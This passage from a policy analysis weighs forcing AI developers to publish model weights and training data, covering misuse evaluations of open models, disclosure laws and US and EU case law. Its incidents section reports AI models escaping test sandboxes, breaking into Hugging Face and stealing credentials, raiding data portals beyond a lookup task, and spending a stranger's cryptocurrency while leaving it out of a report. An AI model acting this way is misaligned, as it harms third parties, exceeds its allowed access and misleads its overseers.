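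They compared the biology copy with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model at the time, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. The table gives the results for the four tests that OpenAI ran itself.

| Test | What it measures | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
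| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | Too close to call |
| TroubleshootingBench | Working out why experiments failed | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The non-profit SecureBio ran four more tests. On average, the biology copy did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

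Training a copy of gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges hardly improved it. It did slightly better on professional-level problems, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. No model got through any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. Someone searching a program's code in private might manage that many attempts, but on a live network the attempts would probably attract attention.

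OpenAI uses the label "High" for models that could significantly increase the risk of severe harm, for example by giving a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the versions of gpt-oss trained for misuse fell short of this level. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss. OpenAI therefore judged that releasing the weights would add little risk, and published them.

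This was a careful test, and one of its flaws probably exaggerated the marginal risk. OpenAI didn't give the other open-weight models the same hostile training, so their scores understate what an attacker could get from them. Other flaws could have made gpt-oss look safer than it was. A real attacker might have better training data, or restore the material that OpenAI filtered out. Most of the biology questions were harmless substitutes for steps in an attack, and OpenAI made the final decision about its own product.

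Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release, though Thinking Machines did something similar with its Inkling models. Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests.

The result is also a poor guide to what would happen if OpenAI had to publish its best models. When it published gpt-oss, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released in July 2025, as High capability in biology and chemistry. A rule requiring same-day publication would have covered the model behind ChatGPT Agent as well as the weaker one OpenAI had cleared.

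### Tests of newer open models

Open models became much better at hacking over the following year. In July 2026, the British and American testing bodies jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot AI published the model's weights. Their main test was ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each.

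In tests of hacking ability, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model. Leading American models averaged 76.2% overall, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the last stage of an attack. The best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws tested.

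These scores give a rough idea of how much marginal risk depends on who publishes. Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 raised the best score of any downloadable model by eight percentage points. If an American company had published one of the leading closed models that month, the score would have risen by about another 44 points. Attackers could also have privately run a model able to complete attacks that Kimi K3 could not. Test scores don't measure harm directly, but the comparison shows why evidence from voluntary releases probably understates the danger of requiring the leading developers to publish.

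The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards, so the 76.2% overstates the help ordinary customers would have got, but publishing the weights would remove that protection. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and it completed one of ten runs on a simulated company network. The safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had been almost as ineffective in AISI's tests.

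The evidence on biology is weaker. The joint test of Kimi K3 covered only hacking. Struppek and colleagues included biological requests in their tests of its successor, but even if a model complied with such requests, that wouldn't show that a novice could use its advice to make a pathogen. A better test would compare how far novices got with a harmless laboratory task when some had the model and others had only ordinary tools.

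### Recorded incidents

The clearest recorded harm from open-weight models is their use to make synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making it. Publishing the weights probably added a lot to this harm, because a company that runs a closed image model can block such requests and ban the people who make them.

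Incidents with open language models have mostly been less serious. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped a closed test environment in Britain by exploiting a configuration mistake and reached the internet. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports no direct harm. Cheap open models have also contributed to Britain's recent rise in AI-assisted attacks.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, one of the most serious incidents on record, came from closed models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had altered the public models or datasets on its site.

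Five days later, OpenAI (2026) traced the intrusion to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the usual filters to test them on a hacking benchmark. The models got onto the internet through a flaw in the software that the test environment used to fetch outside programs, then worked out that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

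Further cases became public in October. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OpenAI models that were asked to look up public data but instead broke into live systems and took private records. Another model ran out of money for a coding task, so it spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

The models that broke into Hugging Face had reduced safeguards, much as published models would when run on private machines, so the incident counts against compelled publication. It also shows that keeping weights secret doesn't protect other people from the developer's own mistakes, though OpenAI could shut down the prototype and restrict access to it.

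### Why misuse of open models is hard to count

Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but couldn't tell whether the agent used a closed or an open-weight model. OpenAI could identify the models because it had been running them. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no company would have had similar records, and investigators might never have identified the model.

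A closed developer can check its customers' requests for signs of misuse and publish what it finds, but nobody does this for a model on a private computer. Attackers can also use other people's machines. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers built an AI agent that takes over exposed AI models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

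A simple calculation shows how much misuse such a record could miss. Suppose that investigators have a probability *q* of discovering each case of misuse and tracing it to an open model. If there have been *n* independent cases, the chance that they have recorded none is

(1 − *q*)^*n*.

If each case of misuse had a 1% chance of being recorded, there would be about a 60% chance that none of fifty cases was recorded. At a 20% chance per case, the probability of having no records would fall to 11% after only ten cases. These rates are invented, but the lower one seems more realistic for private misuse. Few recorded cases are therefore weak evidence that little misuse has happened.

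The record is more informative about catastrophes, because people would notice a man-made pandemic even if they never learned which model had helped to cause it. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. This is some evidence that the models then available did not make catastrophe easy, though it is very weak evidence about more capable ones. Their warning against mistaking it for evidence of safety therefore goes slightly too far.

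Records of closed models have gaps too, because the developer decides what to disclose. OpenAI's security team had noticed its models' unusual activity, but Hugging Face was the first to tell the public about the break-in.

The wave of critical software flaws reported in October 2026 is also inconclusive. Lambert saw it as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, but also thought that more people were working behind the scenes to fix flaws. The increase in reports could therefore reflect more attacks, better defence or both.

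Researchers are developing ways to tell from a model's weights which earlier model it came from. According to Casper and colleagues, these methods could help researchers study how open models spread and what people use them for. The methods work best on publicly shared models, since an investigator would need to obtain a criminal's private copy before testing it.

### Research, audits and defence

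Open weights have also let researchers find out how weak the safeguards are. Hossain and colleagues needed the weights of all 21 models they tested, including those of the defended models, which their creators had published. They also released their testing tools, so developers can now run the same tests before publishing a new model. Without this work, developers might still be relying on defences that only their inventors had tested.

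Much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works, also requires access to weights. DeepSeek's R1 gave independent researchers a model close to the frontier to study.

Much of the research on safeguards uses models far smaller than frontier models. The main TamperBench experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters, although Hossain and colleagues also tried models with 32 billion and 70 billion. Kimi K3, by comparison, has 2.8 trillion. Safety methods that work on small models may not work on large ones, so researchers would learn a lot from the weights of a leading closed model. This is a better safety argument for compelled publication than the hope that many outsiders will notice faults.

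Published weights also let auditors study a model separately from the developer's service. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared the model on Moonshot AI's own service, with its filter on, with the published weights on another company's service, without that filter. The audit covered areas including honesty, persuasion and dangerous knowledge, and used three other models as a control. Such an audit can show whether a product's good behaviour depends on the model or on the filter around it. Here, the model's reasoning mode was also on in one version and off in the other, so the filter alone may not explain the differences. Another auditor could use the same weights to repeat the comparison with only the filter changed.

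Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion is a good example of defensive use. After closed models refused to analyse the attack, the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the attacker's actions in order, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days, and the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. The company now advises other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own infrastructure before an attack.

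But Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safety measures on closed models. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face special access for defenders, though using this access would still mean sending sensitive logs to another company.

Publishing the weights of OpenAI's models would help people investigate why those models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour, and everyone else had to wait for their findings. With the weights, any qualified researcher could try to reproduce the behaviour, but so could anyone who wanted to use it for another attack.

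### Models stronger than those already public

The record of harm from open models capable of serious hacking covers only a few months. Kimi K3 couldn't complete any of the ExploitBench attacks in July 2026, but GLM-5.3, released in August, has since built working attacks on the Firefox browser. Many criminals may not have learned how to use such a model yet. GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest test network on every attempt, is probably much more dangerous than either Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

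Harm may also rise suddenly as models improve, because a small chance of failing at each step adds up over a long attack. In a 32-step attack, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes only about 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes about 72% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can retry some of them, but a modest improvement can still turn a model that almost always fails into one that usually succeeds. A record of little harm from the weaker model would therefore give little warning of harm from the stronger one.

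The same may be true of biology. The most thorough public test in that field is of gpt-oss, an August 2025 model that fell below OpenAI's High level. Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach that level if progress continued. If a regulator retests a stronger model before publication, independent experts should run the tests, using more biological data than OpenAI did.

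## Publishing training data

Outsiders can learn how a model behaves from its weights, but they often need the training data to find out why. Developers make the weights themselves but gather most of the data from other people, who may object to its publication. A publication law would therefore face different obstacles for data than for weights, and a delay would do much less to remove the obstacles for data.

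### Describing, sharing and publishing data

A developer can describe its data, let selected people search or study it, or put the whole dataset online. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) work out how much disclosure different purposes need. The table simplifies their scheme.

| | What outsiders get | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Description | An account of the sources, dates, licences and filtering | Roughly what kinds of material went in, if the account is honest |
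| Vetted access | Search results, samples or supervised use of the dataset | Whether it contains a particular book or test question; how well it represents a group of people |
| Full publication | The dataset itself | All of this, and how to train an equivalent model if the code is public too |

A novelist who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular book needs at least a search tool that gives a yes-or-no result. Shen and colleagues found no law that requires one. Such a tool is harder to build than it sounds, because the same passage may appear in reviews, quotations and pirated copies, and somebody has to decide what counts as a match.

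Giving vetted researchers access to training data is less risky than letting them download weights, because they can search the data on the developer's servers without downloading any of it.

### What the law requires

No law in force appears to require developers to publish the training data itself. The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 require descriptions of the data, and a bill in Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), would require something similar. The table draws on the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026).

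| | EU AI Act | California's AB 2013 | H.R. 8094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, including open-source ones | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use | Developers of the largest models |
| What they disclose | A summary that follows the Commission's template | A high-level summary of the datasets | Facts about training, under rules the Federal Trade Commission would write |
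| Status | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Introduced in March 2026 |

The EU rule has no delay. According to Slaughter and May's *EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training content*, developers must publish the summary of a model's training content by the day the model goes on the EU market. For models already on the market when the rule took effect, developers have until August 2027.

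Under the Commission's template, developers must name the large public datasets they used, describe the rest in words, and list the internet domains in the top 10% by amount of content scraped. Small companies can give a shorter list of domains. But developers give the amount of data only in three very broad ranges, say little about licensed material, and need not list individual works. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for weakening a proposal for precise figures, which the Commission did partly to protect trade secrets.

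The template is relevant to the dispute over distillation because it requires developers to name any model on the market whose outputs they used to train their own. An accurate summary for Kimi K3 would therefore show whether Moonshot AI trained it on Claude's answers.

California's law covers twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). They include whether the data contains copyrighted or personal material and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The state provides no template and names no agency to enforce the law. Shen and colleagues expect the attorney general to rely on a general law against unfair competition, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The EU can fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

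xAI wants the courts to strike the California law down, mainly because it regards its choice of datasets as a trade secret. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, as Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) describes. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

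H.R. 8094 has sponsors from both parties, led by Democrat Don Beyer. He wants the public to learn how companies train and test their models without forcing the companies to give away their "secret sauce". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supports the bill. Joshua Levine of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, fears that it will mostly produce lawsuits. His fear has some basis, since Shen and colleagues point out that an honest disclosure under AB 2013 can help a copyright owner sue. Unlike the EU's law, the bill exempts fully open-source models. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

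### Whether developers have complied

For most of the EU rule's first year, the leading companies ignored it. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reported in March, when the Commission could not yet issue fines, that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries of their training data. Some companies had offered a paragraph or two in other documents. The five summaries that the researchers could assess came mainly from open-source developers, and four passed.

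That finding is now out of date. Around the middle of the year, Maynard's *EU AI Act training transparency* counted summaries for eleven models from seven providers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta but not Anthropic or xAI. By 7 August, five days after fines became possible, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries. Its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80 by early December, including summaries from Anthropic, xAI, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek but none from Moonshot AI.

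Another 46 models appear to lack a summary they should have. They include gpt-oss and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face. AIAL calls this count preliminary, and summaries for closely related models may cover some of these models.

The bigger problem now is how little the summaries contain. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not give the version. Common Crawl publishes new versions periodically, so readers can't tell which pages the model learned from. Some summaries were so well hidden that the researchers found them by accident.

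AIAL grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness. The summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, Claude Fable 5.1's got a C and a D+, and DeepSeek-V4's got a D+ for both. One summary from the French start-up Pleias got an A+ for both. These grades depend on how much detail AIAL thinks the law requires, and the companies might disagree. But if a start-up can write a good summary, cost can't be what stops OpenAI from writing one.

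The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that EU officials asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, and contacted developers that had published no summary of their training data. The officials can check whether a developer filled in the summary template properly, but won't check individual works.

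### Copyright, licences and privacy

Publishing training data in full would put other people's books, articles and photographs online, often without their permission, while publishing only a description of the data would reveal little of their work.

The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of data information* notes that copyright exceptions in the EU, Japan and Singapore let developers copy protected works to train AI, within limits, but that the EU's exceptions do not let anyone post those works on the internet. A developer there could therefore legally train a model on a newspaper article and then break the law by publishing the dataset that contains it. The United States has no such exception, and its courts are still working out when training counts as fair use.

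Copyright rules differ between countries, which makes it hard to use only works that are out of copyright. The first version of Mickey Mouse is now free to use in the United States, but German copyright still protects it under a treaty from 1892. Documents written by American government employees are free to use in the United States but can be protected elsewhere. A company that posts a dataset has to follow the law of every country where people can open it, rather than the law of one country, as it would for a private copy. No reliable register records who owns each work.

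Developers also buy data, sometimes on exclusive terms. OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, $250 million over five years for access to its archives. If OpenAI had to publish the archives, competitors would get them for free, and News Corp would have much less left to sell. Publishers would probably refuse to license anything to a developer that had to publish its data.

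Personal information may be the hardest obstacle. Scraped web pages contain names, addresses and accounts of illnesses, and some developers also train on conversations with their users. Removing names may not be enough if the rest of a conversation still identifies the person. After publication, a developer could still delete someone's records from its own servers on request, but not from copies that other people had downloaded.

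### Whether a delay would help

Delaying the release of weights lets the developer earn its money back and gives defenders time to prepare, but neither benefit helps the owners of copyrighted training data. In the EU and the United States, copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. If someone writes a blog post in 2026 and dies in 2066, the copyright runs until the end of 2136. A 24-month deadline starting in 2026 would require publication in 2028, 108 years before the copyright expires.

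Delaying publication doesn't resolve privacy concerns, since a medical history is still private after two years. When OpenAI's exclusive licence to News Corp's archive expires, OpenAI loses its right to use the archive, but News Corp still holds the copyright.

A delay can reduce the commercial value of the developer's choices about training data. The EU template leaves out the exact mix of sources because competitors could copy it. A year later, that mix would be worth less to competitors but still useful to researchers. A law could therefore require a short summary at release and a fuller description, with proportions and filtering rules, twelve months later. The developer should still record the details at the start, because web pages change or disappear, which makes a list of addresses less useful over time.

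### Data information and its critics

Because of these copyright problems, the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires information about the data rather than the data itself. A developer would state which version of each source it used, when and how it retrieved the material, and how it processed the text. A skilled person could then collect the same material and train an equivalent model. Both would have copied the material only for training, which the exceptions allow. Requiring the data itself would mean that only companies that keep their models closed could use those exceptions.

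Critics doubt that the description would be enough. A participant in the forum discussion *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* questioned whether anyone could rebuild a substantially equivalent system without the data, and suggested that some organisation should try. The suggestion is fair, because even with perfect records, anyone rebuilding the dataset would find that some pages had disappeared and some owners had since opted out, and nobody has a good measure of how much that would change the model.

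A long-standing contributor to Debian, a free operating system run by volunteers, took a middle position. The contributor said that people who want to change a model usually work from its weights, because retraining costs too much, and that those who want to understand it may learn more from a good description than from trillions of words of raw text. But the contributor also mentioned that Debian tests whether software is complete by checking whether the original author has something that everyone else lacks. A developer that keeps the only copy of its training data has such an advantage.

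*Training data access*, another forum discussion, draws a distinction more useful to legislators, between handing over data and disclosing what it was. Developers often find it hard to hand over the data, but they can always describe it at some level of detail. Legislators can then debate how much detail to require.

### What outsiders could check

Current summaries of training data are almost impossible for outsiders to verify. A model can learn from a document without repeating it, so failing to extract a book from a model doesn't show that the developer left the book out. Courts also have trouble establishing what a model was trained on. In a copyright case, Meta said it had trained on only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period, which the judge called "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

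With the full data, copyright owners could search for their work, and privacy regulators could look for sensitive records. Researchers could also check whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. Open-weight models trail closed ones by more on private benchmarks than on public ones, and the training data would help show whether the public scores are inflated. James Landay argues in the Stanford HAI article that without data researchers can't study how a model acquired its cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different groups.

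Most of these checks don't require publication. A search tool would let copyright owners check whether a dataset includes their work, and Shen and colleagues think a large random sample could be enough to judge how representative a dataset is. Under Landay's own standard, a thorough, auditable account can take the place of the raw data. Publication could also make some problems worse. When investigators found images of child abuse in a public dataset, for example, taking the dataset down would not have removed any copies already downloaded.

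Reproducing a model from scratch is the main use that requires the full data, or something very close to it. Few organisations could afford to reproduce a frontier model. Universities could still train smaller models on parts of the data to test which parts produced a particular behaviour.

### Whether data keeps competitors out

Kristelia García, a legal scholar, thinks exclusive licences are creating "data moats" around the richest AI companies. As AI-generated text fills the web, archives written by people become more valuable, and a start-up can't match a nine-figure offer for them. García also describes a loop in which a company attracts users with exclusive content, improves its AI with data on what they do, and so attracts more users.

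Abbott and Marar disagree in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, where they treat data as an ordinary startup cost that investors will cover if the business looks promising. Developers can use open datasets, scrape the web, buy from brokers or generate synthetic data. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its competitors, but by November 2024 seventeen other laboratories had models that outperformed it. Abbott and Marar warn that forcing digital platforms to share data with rivals could discourage companies from creating and improving platforms and AI models.

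The record since then mostly supports Abbott and Marar on general-purpose models. Moonshot AI has come within about three months of the frontier, presumably without a deal with News Corp. If it got there partly by distilling American models, though, it may have benefited indirectly from their training data. New models also don't always win customers. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, both built on OpenAI's models, still had about 74% of the chatbot market in December 2025, according to Abbott and Marar's own figures.

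Data is more likely to be a barrier to competition when nobody sells a substitute. The best example is the record of what hundreds of millions of people ask a chatbot and how they react to its answers, which a competitor can't scrape or buy from a broker. But these conversations are private, so they are also the data that a government could least reasonably require developers to publish. A law that exempted personal and licensed data would mainly release data that competitors could already collect themselves.

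For licensed archives, García's proposal is better than publication. A content owner could sell exclusive access for a limited time, perhaps six months, after which any developer could license the material at a rate set by law. The rate would be somewhat unattractive to the owner, to encourage it to make its own deals with several developers instead. This works much like a publication deadline, except that only developers get the data and the owner is paid. If publishers responded to compulsory publication by refusing to license anything, García's proposal would help a start-up more than a public dataset would.

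### What Apertus shows

Some developers already build models that they can open completely. The Swiss AI Initiative, a project of public universities, released Apertus in September 2025 with its weights, training code and the scripts for rebuilding its training set from public sources. The project excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including older copies of their pages, and tried to remove personal information. AIAL gave the EU summary for Apertus an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. The summary for a newer version, Apertus 1.5, got a B+ and an A+.

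The largest model in the first release has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3, and is much less capable than frontier models. But the project also had far fewer chips than Moonshot AI or OpenAI, so the gap doesn't show how much capability a developer loses by using only data it can share.

Apertus shows that developers have to plan for openness before they collect any data. OpenAI can't retroactively get permission for everything used to train GPT-6.2 Astra. A duty to publish data would therefore have to apply only to models whose training started after the law passed, and developers would need to know by then which data they could use.

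### Dangerous material that developers filter out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found that removing documents about biological threats from the training data makes a model harder to misuse. A badly drafted publication law could undo some of that benefit by requiring developers to publish the data as they first collected it. They would then have to publish the dangerous documents too, perhaps with the scores their filters had given them.

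Publishing only the data left after filtering is safer but could still reveal what was removed. If a developer started from a known version of Common Crawl, anyone with enough storage could compare the two datasets and list the missing pages. Most would be spam, duplicates or harmless pages that the filter had caught by mistake, so the list would be a poor guide to making a weapon. The pages were also already on the public web. The list would add risk by narrowing the search for dangerous material, especially if the developer also had to say why it removed each page.

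The law could let developers withhold the safety filter's decisions from the public and show them to vetted auditors. Withholding them matters more if the law also requires developers to publish the weights, because someone could then try to restore a filtered model's knowledge of pathogens by finding the documents the filter removed and training the model on them. A labelled list would tell them which documents to use.

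## Whether a government could compel publication and enforce it

After deciding what developers must publish and when, a legislature would still have to defend the law in court and stop companies from working around it. In the United States, the main legal obstacle is the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which forbids the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation.

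### Model weights as property

The Takings Clause protects weights only if they are property, and they probably are. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that American copyright requires a human author, whereas a mathematical process produces weights. Patents cover only inventions specific enough to define. That leaves trade secrets, which are valuable business information that the owner keeps confidential. Unlike copyright, which survives publication, all rights in a trade secret end once it becomes public.

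A regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of property is automatically a taking. Otherwise, courts consider how much value the owner loses, whether the owner invested with a reasonable expectation of keeping the property, and the character of the government's action. Few cases apply these tests to trade secrets, so any prediction about model weights is uncertain.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). To sell a pesticide, a company had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit test data. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million producing its data. The law let the agency use that data to assess competitors' products and disclose much of it to the public. The Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets, but that the outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted the data.

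| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about whether the agency could disclose it | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency would keep trade secrets confidential | Yes, unless Monsanto received fair compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | The agency could use and disclose the data on stated terms | No |

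The Court thought it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use its data after disclosure, because the data's value as a secret lay in competitors not having it. By that reasoning, a developer that could still run its model after publication would have lost its property. The Court also accepted that helping competitors can be a public use. Congress had wanted to avoid duplicate research and bring products to market sooner, and these aims are close to the competition argument for publishing weights.

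The 1978 rules resemble a publication deadline. For ten years, the agency could not use data on a new ingredient to approve a competitor's product without the owner's permission. Until the end of the fifteenth year, the competitor had to offer payment, and an arbitrator could settle the amount. A law on weights could similarly let the developer keep them secret for a year, then require companies hosting the model to pay a fee for a period.

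### Tobacco, raisins and the right to sell

The First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002) is less encouraging for compelled publication. In 1996 Massachusetts ordered tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand in order of quantity. The state could publish the lists if this "could reduce risks to public health". The companies had spent millions of dollars developing their recipes, and brands such as Marlboro were worth billions.

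Two of the three judges ruled against the law, for different reasons. Judge Torruella weighed the three factors and concluded that Massachusetts would destroy the secrets completely for a speculative benefit. Texas already collected similar lists in confidence, and Minnesota publicised only certain harmful ingredients. Judge Selya thought the companies' reasonable expectation of secrecy was enough to decide the case, and was inclined to treat destroying a trade secret as an automatic taking.

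Massachusetts had relied on *Monsanto* to argue that a company that disliked the terms could stop selling there. Torruella replied that Monsanto had received something in return, including a registration and a period of exclusive use, and that permission to sell a legal product was not a benefit the state could trade for secrets. The Supreme Court later took a similar line in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). According to SCOTUSblog, it held that the government can't make raisin growers surrender part of their crop without compensation as a condition of selling the rest across state lines. According to the summary *Takings Clause*, the Court distinguished *Monsanto* by observing that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack."

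American developers don't need a licence to sell a model, so a standalone duty to publish looks more like the Massachusetts law than the pesticide scheme. Congress could create a licence and make publication one of its terms. Frontier models seem closer to dangerous products like pesticides than to raisins, and their developers have said as much. But the danger that strengthens the case for licensing a model also weakens the case for giving its weights to everyone. Musser says legal scholars disagree about whether a government may demand trade secrets in exchange for a licence. The Manhattan Institute's proposal to trade antitrust protection for publication would be easier to defend, because companies have no right to that protection.

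Torruella's comparison with Texas and Minnesota also suggests that the law's purpose matters. If Congress said that publication was for safety research, a developer could argue that confidential access for testers would be enough. That argument doesn't work if the purpose is to let many companies host the model, although the developer could still propose an equal-access rule instead.

Musser notes that emergencies and public health sometimes justify taking property without payment. Those exceptions might support a law requiring developers to share safety-test results, but it would be odd to use them to justify requiring the release of a model that had failed its tests.

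### Rules for future models, and the bill for existing ones

A publication rule has a better chance in court if it covers only models that developers start training after it passes. A company that has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model can argue that it invested expecting the weights to stay secret, while one that starts afterwards knows the terms, as Monsanto did after 1978. The Institute for Law & AI makes this point about California's AB 2013, the training-data summary law that xAI is challenging. Courts look at the law in force when a company developed the information, and AB 2013 also applies to models released before it passed, which could help xAI.

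But advance notice doesn't settle whether a disclosure law is valid. Torruella rejected the idea that such a law becomes valid simply because it was enacted years ago, citing a Supreme Court ruling about land. If notice were always enough, a state could abolish any kind of property by announcing the change and waiting. New weights could also reveal design ideas that the developer had worked out before the law passed.

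The public would lose little if the law exempted existing models, because within a year or two it would probably cover nearly every model competitors wanted.

A federal law also has an advantage over a state one. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court held that a judge should not have blocked the federal pesticide rules, because the company could sue the government for compensation afterwards. Musser says the entire Massachusetts law was struck down because it gave the tobacco companies no way to claim compensation, and recommends that new disclosure laws include arbitration. A court would then be less likely to strike down the law and might only have to decide how much compensation the developer should get.

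That amount could be very large, and it depends heavily on the delay. Suppose that a model would earn $10 billion over its life, after running costs, and that this income again halves every six months. The income still to come after *D* months is

$10 billion × 2^(−*D*/6).

Publication on the day of release would put all $10 billion at risk. The amount at risk falls to $7.1 billion after three months, $2.5 billion after twelve and about $0.6 billion after twenty-four. Even if developers kept part of this income, a government that had to compensate several companies for several models a year would pay far more under Gold's same-day rule than under a twelve-month deadline.

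### Compelled access in Europe

European competition law offers a narrower remedy, in which the authorities order a dominant company to deal with its rivals. EU law forbids companies to abuse a dominant position, and refusing to supply something competitors need can be an abuse. The cases *Magill*, *Bronner* and *IMS* set strict conditions for when it is. The product must be indispensable, the refusal must threaten to eliminate competition in the market that depends on it, and the company must have no objective justification. If intellectual property is involved, the refusal must also block a new product. EU authorities have since applied looser tests, notably in a case against Microsoft.

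Zapata Sevilla argues in *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* that the test should stay strict for AI models, because the market is still young and a company that expects to share its model has less reason to improve it. Large technology companies also take risks, as the failures of Windows Phone and Google Plus showed, so looking only at their successes makes their profits seem safer than they are. Zapata Sevilla would encourage voluntary licensing first, and would compel access only if the sole explanation for a refusal was a wish to exclude competitors. Objective evidence of that wish might include a company giving up short-term profit to damage a rival.

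Inge Graef, a legal scholar whom Zapata Sevilla criticises, favours easier access for competitors where a company's position is entrenched. She argues that if customers can't easily leave, a better product may never displace the incumbent, so the law should at least protect competitors that build on the incumbent's product. This is a good argument for settled markets, but the market for AI models hasn't settled. Open-weight models are about three months behind, so a competitor would struggle to show that Claude was indispensable.

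Zapata Sevilla's test would be hard to meet, because one believable explanation for the developer's conduct would defeat the claim. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, it gave up a paying customer that was also a competitor, which looks like the right kind of evidence. But Anthropic could say that it didn't want to supply a company that OpenAI might buy.

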